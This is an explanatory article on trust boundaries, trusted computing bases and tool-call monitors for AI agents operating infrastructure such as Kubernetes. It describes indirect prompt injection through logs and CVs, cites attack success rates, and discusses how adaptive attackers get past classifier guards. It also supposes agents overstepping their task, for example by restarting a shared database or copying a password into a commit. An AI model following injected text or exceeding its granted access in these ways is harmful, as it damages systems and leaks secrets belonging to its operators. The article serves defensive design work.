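# Trust boundaries and privilege separation for AI agents that use tools and infrastructure

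## Why an agent must be separated from the authority it uses

Privilege separation gives few rights to the part of a program that handles untrusted input and keeps the rest in a small separate part. Programmers developed it for operating systems and network services, well before language models could call tools. The interface between the two parts is a trust boundary, where the system has to check data and requests because they pass between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. AI agents raise the same problem because an agent that can run code or change a group of servers reads text written by strangers and acts with its owner's credentials, often within the same minute.

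*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic computing as AI models that work on computer systems for people by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. In each round, a program sends the model its instructions, the user's task and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns text, which may propose a tool call by giving a tool's name and some arguments. The program passes the call on, the tool does the work, and the program adds the result to the model's input for the next round. The loop ends when the model answers without proposing a call. "Agent" here means the model and this program together. The model only produces text, and other software must act on that text to affect the world, so a proposed call can be checked before it is carried out.

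Suppose a company's card payment service is failing, and the on-call engineer asks an operations agent to restart it. The agent has a sandbox and two adapters, which are pieces of code that turn tool calls into operations on real systems. The Kubernetes adapter can inspect and restart running services, and the Git adapter can read and change the repository that holds the payment service's code and configuration. The sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent runs scripts it writes itself, for instance to search a large log.

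Kubernetes is a widely used system for running software in containers across a group of machines. The group is called a cluster, and each machine is a node. Kubernetes starts and stops software in units called pods, each with one or more containers that run together on one node. Namespaces divide a cluster's contents into named groups that can have different permissions, so the payment team's pods can be in one namespace and the website's in another. People and programs read and change the cluster's state through its API server. A program inside a pod identifies itself to the API server with a service account, whose permissions determine which requests the server accepts. To restart the payment service, Kubernetes replaces its pods with new ones.

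### What a valid credential leaves open

The simplest arrangement would be to give the agent a service account. Every call would carry a valid credential, and the API server would refuse any call the account isn't permitted to make. This is ordinary access control, and it's worth having. But the API server has no information about tonight's task, so it can't check whether a permitted call belongs to it.

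Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, argue that an agent with a person's credential gets the person's access without the judgment that normally limits its use. They imagine an agent that has to summarise the issues of one engineering project with a credential that can read many projects. The server accepts a request to read any of them, even though the organisation considers only one to be part of the job. The operations agent can also misuse its access without an attacker. Suppose the log shows that the payment service can't get a database connection. The agent might restart the database as well as the service, taking down every other service that depends on it, or explain its diagnosis by copying a block of configuration that contains a password into a commit message. Each call would look reasonable when the agent made it,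 and the account would allow it. Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda Data, a company that runs a product of the kind they recommend, and they make this part of their case with constructed examples. Their reasoning doesn't depend on how often such failures happen, but the frequency does affect how much effort is worth spending to prevent them.

An attacker can make matters worse through prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text that it should only treat as material to work on. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the agent and leaves the text where the agent will read it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.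 The operations agent could encounter such text in the payment service's log, which may contain whatever customers typed into an order form. When the agent reads the log, its contents become part of the text from which the model produces its next call, and the agent sends that call under a valid service account.

David C's title refers to SQL injection, an older flaw in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the data separate so that the database engine never executes the data. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that designers should focus on safeguards outside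 the model that limit what it can do.

The measurements so far fit that view. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final answer. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants had an advantage over most real attackers because they saw the whole conversation before writing their text, and the paper calls its rates an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn.

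Even the low end of that range is worrying when an agent can reach production systems. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. That figure is rough because real attempts aren't independent, but a customer who can fill in an order form once can usually do it 200 times.

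Two benchmarks find higher rates with their own attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that, on average, a language model judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised and a rule-based check counted 15.4%. Models openly refused in at most 1% of runs. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), between 11% and 23% of injections succeeded on five undefended models. A defence called Spotlight, which marks untrusted text for the model, lowered the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 11.1% to 8.1% but left the rate on Kimi K2.5 unchanged at about 17.5%. The three sets of figures can't be ranked because they use different attacks and different definitions of success. The models named date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may well resist attacks better.

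Even with better resistance, an agent would be poorly placed to guard itself, because a prompt that forbids certain calls relies on the same model that an attacker is trying to steer with injected text. Christodorescu and colleagues consider a guard that correctly denies forbidden access 99% of the time, and point out that an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. It is sounder to assume, as Millstone and colleagues do, that the agent may propose any call it can express, and that the protection should work the same way whether the cause was an attack, a model error or excessive zeal.

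### The reference monitor and the principles around it

That assumption is more than fifty years old. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined for the US Air Force how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Anderson thought the defences against outsiders were broadly adequate, but he worried about malicious users who already had legitimate access and could write programs. Operating systems then had 100,000 instructions or more, nearly all of which ran with full privileges, so a flaw almost anywhere could give such a user control of the whole machine.

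Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a running program to use data, another program or a device with what the user behind that program may do. It also checks the kind of use, so that permission to read doesn't become permission to write. He set three requirements for any implementation:

- The system must always invoke it, for every program, including the operating system's own.
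- It must be tamper-proof, since nobody can vouch for a mechanism that others can alter.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it until they are confident that it is correct.

All three requirements apply almost unchanged to the operations agent. If a script in the sandbox can open its own connection to the API server, some calls bypass the monitor. If the Git adapter can write to the repository that holds the monitor's rules, the agent can change its own limits. The requirement of small size rules out a language model as the monitor, because nobody can yet prove how one will behave on every input. It is also the hardest requirement for ordinary software to meet, because a monitor that has to interpret calls to dozens of different systems soon grows large.

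*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms (reproduced in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). One of them, complete mediation, requires every access to every object to pass a check of authority. The rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. It also casts doubt on designs that save time by reusing an earlier decision, because the authority may have changed since. For example, an agent that got permission to restart a service at two o'clock shouldn't still have it at nine merely because some component cached the answer.

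Least privilege is the rule that each program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. Its main purpose is to limit damage from accidents and errors, and it also reduces the number of programs an auditor must read when somebody misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder also describe separation of privilege, under which an action needs two keys held by different people or programs. Privilege separation, the subject here, instead splits a program into a weak part and a strong part.

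### The confused deputy

A program with a modest set of rights can still use the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users who ran a compiler there could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on language use in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler had permission to write there and allowed it to overwrite the billing information.

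Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong only when the operators gave the compiler its new permission. Checking file names wouldn't have helped much, since some users had good reason to write to that directory and the list of sensitive files kept changing. The problem, he concluded, was that the compiler held authority from both the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and couldn't specify which authority it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a system call to switch between the two, but soon found applications that needed more than two.

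Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of the file's name, and the compiler would write using only that ticket's authority. A user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket to give the compiler for that file.

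The Kubernetes adapter can become a confused deputy in Hardy's sense if it holds broad rights and uses them for whoever sends it a call. Tickets, or some other way of passing along the requester's own authority, address that problem. The agent is a harder case because it receives the engineer's request and a customer's text as one sequence of tokens, with no dependable record of which words came from whom. Hardy's compiler always distinguished whose output was whose and lacked only a way to specify it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they lack that distinction. An agent with two legitimate tickets can still pick the wrong one because of something it read.

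### How OpenSSH split its privileges

OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine, is an example of thorough separation. Its server has to accept data from anyone on the internet. It also needs the rights of the superuser, the all-powerful Unix account, to use the machine's private key, check passwords and start a session as the right user. When one process did all of this, a single programming error could let someone who hadn't logged in take over the machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) divided the work between two processes.

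For each new connection the server starts a privileged process, the monitor, which immediately starts a second process, the child. The child gives up its privileges before it handles any data. It switches to a user identity that nothing else uses and confines itself to an empty directory in which it can't create files. From then on the child does all the talking to the network. When it needs something it has no right to do, it sends a request to the monitor over a private channel, and the monitor checks the request, performs the operation and returns only the result. The permitted requests depend on how far the login has got:

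| Stage | What the child may request | What stays with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Parameters for the exchange; a signature that proves the server's identity | Access to files; the private host key |
| User name | Whether this user may log in | The user database |
| Authentication | A check of a password, or of a public key and signature | The password database; the verdict |
| After login | New parameters and signatures when keys change; a terminal | The host key; the right to create terminals |

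The child never receives the private key; it sends a hash of the exchange and gets back a signature. It can't declare a login successful either, because the monitor checks the password itself. In challenge-response authentication, the monitor stores the challenge it issued to the user and checks the reply against it. Some requests are valid only once per connection, and the monitor shuts down if the child sends any request that the current stage doesn't allow. After a successful login, the child hands over its working state and exits, and the monitor starts a new process with only that user's rights.

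Provos and colleagues found that 67.7% of the lines of code, including the encryption and compression libraries, ran without special privilege after the separation. For OpenSSH's own code, the share was 75%. They estimate from this that about two thirds of programming errors would no longer give an attacker extra rights. They acknowledge that this is a rough figure because it assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. Their review of five known flaws is more persuasive. The flaws were in packet handling, channel code, the compression library, Kerberos tickets and challenge-response login, and the separation would have contained all of them. Some were unknown when the programmers did the work. The compression flaw was in other people's code, so no audit of OpenSSH would have found it.

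To separate privileges in OpenSSH, the programmers changed only about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added some 3,000. The time for a login with compression rose only from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds. The project later made the separation mandatory, according to its README file.

The channel between the two processes remained exposed. An attacker who takes over the child can send malformed requests to look for an error in the monitor, so that interface needs the most careful audit. The child can also still connect to other machines on the local network, which may trust it because of its address, and it can exhaust the resources of the machine it runs on. The scheme also assumes that the operating system is sound.

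### Where the analogy with agents holds and where it fails

The agent corresponds to the child process in OpenSSH. It handles the untrusted input, and the design should assume that an attacker may control it completely. Components outside the agent do the monitor's work: a tool controller that permits, changes, holds or refuses each proposed call, adapters that carry calls out, and a credential broker that keeps the secrets. OpenSSH's treatment of its private key applies almost unchanged. The operations agent can get a service restarted without seeing the token that authorises the restart. The monitor also judges requests against its own records, and the tool controller should do the same. If the agent writes that the engineer has approved a change, the controller should look for the approval in a record that the agent can't write to.

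The analogy fails because an agent's requests can't be listed in advance. Provos and colleagues could list theirs because the SSH protocol fixes what a login involves, but an agent's task isn't known until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent should have access only to that issue and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change. By now, however, the agent's context may contain text that other people wrote on the issue page, so an attacker could influence a policy derived from that context. Clearing the context would be safe but would discard the work so far.

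A list of forbidden instructions works no better, because agents are supposed to pick up instructions while they work. Suppose the repository contains a runbook, the team's written procedure for incidents, which tells the reader to drain the payment queue before a restart. A good agent follows that instruction, but the same sentence in a customer's order form is an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that prompt injections generally differ from legitimate instructions in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents track the origin of text poorly, and the tool controller receives the same call in both cases.

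A permitted request is also riskier with an agent than it was in OpenSSH. An attacker who controls the child before login can ask the monitor to check a password, but gains nothing without the right one. An attacker who controls the operations agent can ask for a restart of the payment service at the busiest hour of the year, and the request will look valid because restarting the service is part of the agent's job. Many tools also accept requests too general to judge. Unlike "sign this hash", a request such as "run this command" or "click at this point on the screen" could have almost any effect.

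One proposed workaround, which David C takes from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to lower a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This works well for an assistant that sorts email from strangers. But if the rule were applied strictly, the operations agent would have only a customer's rights as soon as it opened the payment log, and customers can't restart anything. It would help to have a separate agent with no tools read the log, provided that it could return only a narrow answer, such as one error code from a fixed set.

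A fixed list of permissions works better for a narrower job. For the operations agent, an engineer could write a short list: read pods and logs in the payments namespace, restart one named service no more than once in ten minutes, and propose changes to one repository without merging them. This is close to the monitor's table in OpenSSH, and it limits the agent whatever the log contains. But the list will sometimes be too short. If the fault is an expired certificate in another namespace, the agent has to stop and wake somebody. A longer list would let the agent fix the certificate itself, but it could also let anyone who got a sentence into the log change the certificate through the agent.

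## Which components must be trusted

A list of permitted actions limits the agent only while the software that enforces the list works and nobody has tampered with that software. Security engineers call this software, together with everything it relies on, the trusted computing base (TCB). A component is "trusted" if the system's security depends on it, whether or not it is trustworthy.

To find the TCB, a designer states a rule and asks, for each component, whether an attacker who controlled only that component could break the rule. The answer depends on the rule, so the rule has to be specific. Suppose it is "the agent cannot read the payment database password", and the credential broker stores the password and passes it straight to the payment service's pods. The broker is in the TCB because an attacker who controls it has the password. The Git adapter is outside the TCB unless someone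 has ever committed the password to the repository. The Kubernetes adapter is in the TCB only if its service account can read the cluster's stored secrets, open a shell in a payment pod or start a new pod that receives the password.

The operations agent needs at least four rules:

- The password rule: the agent cannot read the payment database password.
- The restart rule: in the cluster, the agent can only read pods and logs in the payments namespace and restart the payment service, at most once in ten minutes.
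- The approval rule: no change the agent proposes to the repository takes effect until an engineer approves it.
- The record rule: the company can find out afterwards what the agent did.

The table below applies the test to each component. The policy engine compares a proposed call with the written policy and returns a decision to the tool controller. The identity provider issues the credentials that programs and people use to prove who they are. The sandbox runtime isolates the sandbox from the rest of its node. The orchestrator here means Kubernetes and the operating-system kernel on each node. The approver's channel carries a held request to the engineer and returns the answer. The agent is assumed to run as a separate process with no credentials of its own.

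| Component | What the rules depend on it to do | What falls if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Nothing | None of the four rules. The attacker can still request anything on the permitted list and mislead the engineer. |
| Agent loop | Nothing, while it runs apart from the checks | The same as for the model. If the checks run in the same process, every rule they enforce. |
| Tool controller | Stop every call that the policy doesn't allow | The restart and approval rules, as far as the adapters' own credentials reach; the record rule if it writes the log |
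| Policy engine | Return the right decision for each call | The restart and approval rules, because the controller would pass forbidden calls |
| Adapters | Describe each call correctly, carry out exactly that operation and return only what the policy allows | Any rule that the adapter's credential is strong enough to break |
| Credential broker | Keep secrets and release each one only for its purpose | The password rule, and any rule that another stored credential can break |
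| Identity provider | Vouch correctly for each caller | Any rule that depends on who is calling, since an attacker can pose as the engineer |
| Sandbox runtime | Keep generated code away from the node and the network | Whatever the node holds or can reach, including the credentials of other pods on it |
| Orchestrator | Enforce permissions, run the right software and keep pods apart | Nearly everything, since the other components run on it |
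| Approver's channel | Show the engineer the real request and return the real answer | The approval rule |
| Audit log | Keep a complete and unaltered record | The record rule; the ten-minute limit if the controller counts restarts from the log; the password rule if the log captured the password |

The test covers one component at a time because overlapping checks change the result. If two components each enforce the same rule, an attacker has to defeat both, and neither is in the TCB for that rule. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents on Kubernetes in which the API server refuses any request from an agent's account to scale a service down to zero copies. That refusal still works if the agent steals a token and bypasses the tool controller, but an attacker who controls the API server can permit the change.

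Whether the agent loop must be trusted depends on where the checks run. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose core policy engine is a library inside the agent's own process. Code that takes over the process can alter the policy or skip the check. The paper promotes a competing design, but it quotes Microsoft's own description of the toolkit as "application-level governance". Some dependence can remain even when the agent and the checks run in separate processes. *AGATE* (2026) presents a defence that intercepts tool calls in the software around the model. It relies on that software to hand over each call, deliver genuine approvals and protect the policy files. The paper includes those functions in its list of trusted components, and notes that leaving the rest of the surrounding software off the list doesn't remove the dependence.

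Approvals need similar care because the engineer's "yes" can look just like a "yes" in a log file. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, therefore relies on a trusted command channel that distinguishes what the user typed from pasted text and tool output. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) protects the record of the agent's actions by putting it, the policy file and the auditor where the agent can't write.

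### Where published lists differ

Podala Narasimha trusts the Kubernetes control plane (the API server and the programs that manage the cluster), the node kernel and container runtime, the policy engines, the gateway (his name for the tool controller) and the identity provider. He distrusts the model, the agent process, everything the agent reads and any code it generates. He doesn't list the adapters, which he calls tool servers, as trusted. But his agent has no network route to the API server, so the tool servers carry out every cluster action and hold the credentials for it. By the test above, they belong in the TCB. The API server's extra policy might limit a compromised tool server, but the version he prints covers only service accounts in a namespace called "agents", so it would not apply to a tool server with an account in any other namespace.

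Millstone and colleagues include the adapter among the trusted components, or at least the part they call the connector. Their policy engine never receives the raw request and decides from the connector's description of it, such as "update this issue". If the connector described a deletion as a read, the engine would correctly apply the policy for reads and could allow the deletion. They also trust the platform to attach the agent's identity to each call, in a place the agent can't write to. The data's owner sets a wide limit and each agent has a narrower policy within it, so an agent that could remove its identity from a call would escape its narrower policy.

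Their list also includes a person, the data policy owner. A checking tool can find contradictions and rules with no effect in a policy, but it can't determine whether the owner meant to grant as much access as the policy allows. An engineer who carelessly allows every action in the payments namespace breaks the restart rule even if all the software works correctly. Podala Narasimha lists only software, which omits this dependence on the policy owner.

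Most of an adapter can be taken out of the TCB. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) does this for remote tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents. It assumes that an attacker may control the program that answers the agent, so it places a separate gate on the provider's side to decide whether the operation can go ahead. The gate works with a verifier and an issuer of short-lived permits, and all three must be trusted. This design helps if they are much smaller and simpler than the program they replace in the TCB.

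*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) removes the adapters from the TCB by moving the check to a lower level. A coding agent, its tools and its scripts run together in a small virtual machine, and a monitor on the host examines the files and network requests that leave it. The monitor handles a request the same way whether a tool or a script produced it, so neither needs to be trusted. The TCB is the isolation layer, the monitor and the host. However, the monitor has less information to work with. A restart would reach it as a web request to the API server, and its policy would have to determine what that request does.

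The list of trusted components is short, but it rests on three assumptions. The monitored channels must be the only way out of the isolated environment, the host and monitor must work correctly, and the model provider must not collude with the attacker. The third assumption is needed because the monitor doesn't check the text that the agent exchanges with the outside model. The provider is therefore part of the trusted computing base for some rules. It doesn't affect the password rule if the agent never reads the password. But it must be trusted for a rule that customer data stays inside the company, because it receives every log line the agent reads. Running the model inside the isolated environment removes this dependence on the provider.

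### The dispute over the language model

Researchers disagree about whether the model itself must be trusted. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, puts the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) in the TCB. It also calls the model an untrusted code generator whose output must be validated before anything executes it. These positions can both be right, because whether the model is in the TCB depends on the rule being enforced. If an attacker replaces the weights, the operations agent may propose the worst calls it can express, but the design already allows for that and the broker still holds the password. The weights are therefore outside the TCB for the password rule. They would be inside it for a rule that the engineer gets an honest account of the fault, because no check on tool calls can make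 a diagnosis truthful.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, exclude every language model from the trusted computing base (TCB). Their TCB contains a parser that accepts a fixed set of actions, a policy engine, a component that labels data and checks where it may go, the tool adapters, and an append-only log. Like David C, they start from the fact that a model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data. Content that imitates an instruction can fool both a classifier trained to separate the two and a second model that guards the first by reading the same text.

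The proof is only a sketch, and it shows that such forgery is possible but not how hard it is. The paper acknowledges that the guarantee it offers in place of a trained defence is also narrow. A fixed gate stops actions the policy forbids, but not harmful uses of permitted ones, such as a badly timed restart.

Keeping language models out of the trusted computing base (TCB) is harder than it sounds. Zou and colleagues' formal list for AgentKernel includes a registry of agent identities, a local kernel that checks the agent's actions, the Linux mechanism that limits system calls, standard cryptography, and interfaces to models, tools and storage. The list contains no language model, but they acknowledge among the limitations that two language-model classifiers are also in the TCB. One affects which content reaches the agent, and the other affects which actions go ahead. They ask whether fixed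 checks could replace the second.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) instead leaves classifiers outside the TCB because fixed code enforces their verdicts. That fails the test. If the policy allows a commit whenever a classifier finds no password in it, anyone who fools the classifier can get a password committed, however reliably the other code enforces the verdict. A classifier is outside the TCB only if it can't widen what the agent may do. It can hold or refuse calls that the fixed rules allow, but it can't release calls they would block. If an attacker fools it, the system is then no weaker than it would be without a classifier.

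KAIROS gives a language model more power than that, within limits. A written policy settles most operations, and the monitor holds the rest until a model or a person decides. Hempel and colleagues put this decision-maker outside the TCB because, whatever it decides, nothing leaves the virtual machine except through the monitor. But a wrong decision can still lead the monitor to release something it shouldn't, and they claim no guarantee against that.

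### A check that is right 99% of the time

Christodorescu and colleagues compare a model in the trusted computing base (TCB) with the no-execute bit, a hardware setting that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor won't run it as a program. Defences can rely on the bit because it works every time, but they can't be certain that a model used as a guard will work. The model also uses continuous numerical representations, so attackers can use search methods to find inputs that look harmless but get past it.

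Even a 1% failure rate matters when forbidden requests can be tried repeatedly. Let *p* be the chance that the guard wrongly permits a forbidden request. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, this chance exceeds 50% at 69 attempts and 95% at 299.

| Guard is right | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
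|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% of the time | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% of the time | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |

Making the guard ten times more accurate lets the defender withstand about ten times as many attempts at the same risk. This is useful against an attacker who must make each attempt by hand, but much less useful against one who can automate them.

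Independence is again only a rough assumption, and attackers may do better or worse than the table suggests. If a guard always gives the same answer to the same text, sending a failed attack a thousand times works no better than sending it once. But an attacker who changes the wording after each refusal can do far better than the table suggests. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from its failures made a filter based on wording almost useless. The 99% also comes from a particular set of test inputs, and attackers choose their own. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a monitor that accounts for its classifiers' error rates, but it has to assume that the attacker can't invalidate its assumptions about those errors, which seems a lot to assume when the classifiers read text the attacker wrote.

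Limiting attempts helps. If fixed code suspends the agent after three refused calls, then by the formula a 99% guard has about a 3% chance of letting something through before the suspension. The count has to persist between sessions, or the attacker gets three more attempts with the next log line.

For rules that code can express, such as "this account can't read secrets", the case for a fixed check is very strong, although ordinary software also fails. A policy engine with a bug makes the same mistake whenever it receives the input that triggers it, so an attacker who knows the bug succeeds every time. Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee likewise holds only if programmers have implemented the gate correctly. But engineers can reproduce a bug, fix it and test the fix, whereas retraining a model changes its odds of failure by an amount that nobody can establish for every input.

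It is weaker for rules that code can't express well, such as whether a configuration change is part of tonight's repair. The safe alternative to a classifier there is to refuse everything doubtful. Hempel and colleagues compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with injected attacks. KAIROS with a language model making the decisions reduced the rate of successful attacks from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed 85.1% of harmless tasks. A strict version that refused anything the policy didn't clearly allow had about the same rate of successful attacks but completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks.

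The designers ran this test on their own system, and a 2.7% failure rate is still too high to protect a password. But the test is useful evidence because *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey published two months earlier, had found no study that compared probabilistic monitoring with hard enforcement on the same tasks. The survey suggests using probabilistic monitors for early warning and hard blocks for clear, serious violations. For the operations agent, fixed permissions could protect the password while a classifier flags odd-looking commits for the engineer.

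### The cost of a large trusted base

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) gives an unusually candid list of what must be trusted in a system that runs long-lived agents. The list covers the system's own managers, the code that sets them up, the providers that carry out operations, the Python interpreter, the storage system and the host operating system. It also covers the person who approves requests and any administrator with direct access to the database, who could alter the evidence. An operator who turns on the graphical interface for convenient approvals must also trust that interface and the outside libraries it depends on, which can add a great deal of code that nobody on the team wrote.

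Each component added to the trusted set is another one to audit, patch and protect. If a rule depends on ten components, compromising any one of them is enough to break it. If each had an independent 1% chance of compromise in a year, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 9.6% chance that at least one would be compromised. This is only a rough guide, because the 1% is invented and components that share a node or a library wouldn't fail independently.

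A short list of trusted components can still cover a lot of code. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents inside other software, trusts only the host application and its own enforcement mechanism. But a host application can be a large business program with hundreds of libraries, and all of that code is then in the TCB. Zhang's longer list may cover no more code, and it is more useful to a reviewer because it names the parts.

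Both the size and the variety of a TCB make it harder to audit. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that AgentKernel's TCB is large, that they haven't minimised it, and that it covers distributed services, operating-system code and language models. Few people could audit all three. Anyone who stole the identity registry's signing key could also forge an identity for any agent.

Giving each key a narrow job limits the damage a thief can do with it but doesn't eliminate it. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a system that passes signed security information from one stage of an agent system to the next. A thief with one stage's key can impersonate that stage but still faces the checks at the others, while a thief with a root key defeats every guarantee that depends on it. Rechecking can also limit the damage. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) tests a compromised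 approver that can forge a properly signed approval. The program that carries out the action first checks it against a separate policy. In most of the tests, that policy matched the known right answer for each task, so a score of zero unsafe actions shows that the program enforced its policy but doesn't show that anyone could write such a good policy in practice.

Removing a permission is often the easiest way to shrink the TCB. To restart the payment pods, the Kubernetes adapter's account only needs permission to delete them, because Kubernetes replaces them automatically. It doesn't need permission to read secrets, open a shell or start pods of its own design. Without those permissions, a flaw in the adapter could interrupt payments but couldn't reveal the password. The people and programs that can change the account's permissions are still in the TCB, since any of them could restore the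 ones removed.

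## The tool controller that checks every call

An adapter's account limits every request the adapter sends, whichever agent asked for it. A tool controller can set a narrower limit for each agent and each call, because it receives the call before the adapter acts on it. Millstone and colleagues describe in detail a controller design they call Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE). It is "out-of-band" because the agent's identity and policy reach the controller by a route the agent can't write to. They tested a simplified version of their employer's product and released that version with the paper.

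### One call from start to finish

Suppose the operations agent is investigating why payments are failing and requests the last thousand entries in the payment service's log. Its call contains a tool name and arguments, such as the service and the number of entries. The platform that runs the agent adds the agent's identity outside these arguments.

The controller uses the identity to find this agent's policy, and stops the call if it can't establish the identity or load the policy. Next, the adapter's connector describes the call in terms that a policy can refer to: the actor, the action, the resource it affects, and the records and fields it covers. The controller checks this description against the policy's rules, then denies the call, permits it, or defers it until someone outside the agent decides. A deferred call sends nothing to the log system while it waits, and counts as denied if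 no decision arrives in time.

The controller can change a permitted call before sending it by narrowing the query, lowering the number of records, or removing a value that the agent isn't allowed to write. Removing a value from an update is safe only if the receiving system keeps the old value when the field is missing, so the controller has to refuse the call unless the connector guarantees this. The controller then sends the request with a credential that the agent never receives.

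The reply also passes through the controller, which first drops whole records that the agent may not read, then removes fields from the rest, then masks sensitive text in what remains, and finally cleans up surrounding information such as error messages. The order matters because a rule might keep only the entries from certain pods, and the controller couldn't apply it after removing the field that names the pod. After a denial, the controller returns a bare failure to the agent, with no policy name or reason, which gives an attacker less help in mapping the rules.

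To filter a reply, the controller needs a description of what the tool returns, and most tools don't come with one. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source Model Context Protocol servers, of which only 234 declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone has to write and maintain a description.

### The owner's ceiling and the agent's restriction

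The data owner's policy sets the limit for every agent, and whoever builds an agent can add a policy that only narrows it.

The paper expresses this as a formula. Let κ stand for the context of the call: the agent, the action, the resource, the arguments and any trusted outside facts, such as the time of day. Let Dₛ be the owner's rules that match this context, and Dₐ the matching rules in the agent's policy. The result of the gate is

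g = GateMeet(κ; Dₛ, Dₐ), where g is deny, defer or permit.

A "meet", a term from the mathematics of ordered sets, is the most permissive outcome that still respects every restriction. For limits of 500 and 100 records, the meet is 100, because a limit of 50 would be stricter than necessary. For two lists of allowed fields, it is the fields on both lists, and for two search conditions, it is the records that satisfy both. The gate's results, from strictest to most permissive, are deny, defer and permit, so the meet of permit and defer is defer.

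The gate also has a starting point. Every call begins as denied, and only a matching rule in the owner's policy can make it eligible for anything else. For the agent's request for log entries, the calculation might go like this:

| | The agent asks for | The owner allows | The agent's policy allows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Permission to read | Permit | No further restriction | Permit |
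| Query | The last hour | The payments namespace | Errors only | Errors in the payments namespace in the last hour |
| Number of records | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Fields | All | Time, pod, message, order number | Time, pod, message, customer email | Time, pod, message |

The agent's policy lists the customer's email address, but the owner's doesn't, so the agent won't get it. The controller handles other calls the same way. If the owner permits restarts and the agent's policy defers them, the controller holds the restart. If the agent's policy permits reading secrets and the owner has no rule about secrets, the controller denies the read.

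Millstone and colleagues prove that the order of the rules doesn't affect the result, and that an agent's policy can never widen what the owner's policy alone allows. The proofs assume that every call goes through the controller and that the connector describes each call correctly. They also treat new permissions differently from new restrictions, because permits within one policy add up. If an owner permits access to payment records on Monday and to refund records on Tuesday, the owner's policy then allows both, and every agent whose own policy doesn't exclude refund records gains access to them.

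Masking is less reliable than removing a field. Removing a field keeps its value out of the reply, but a controller that searches a log message for text that looks like a password may miss one. For the password rule, it is therefore safer to keep the password out of the log than to rely on a mask.

To enforce a limit of one restart in ten minutes, the controller also needs a trustworthy record of past restarts, and it must handle requests for the same service one at a time. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, it could check both before recording either restart and allow both. According to the paper, Redpanda's production version has rules based on history, but the released version doesn't run any, so the published results don't cover this kind of limit.

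### What the evaluation found

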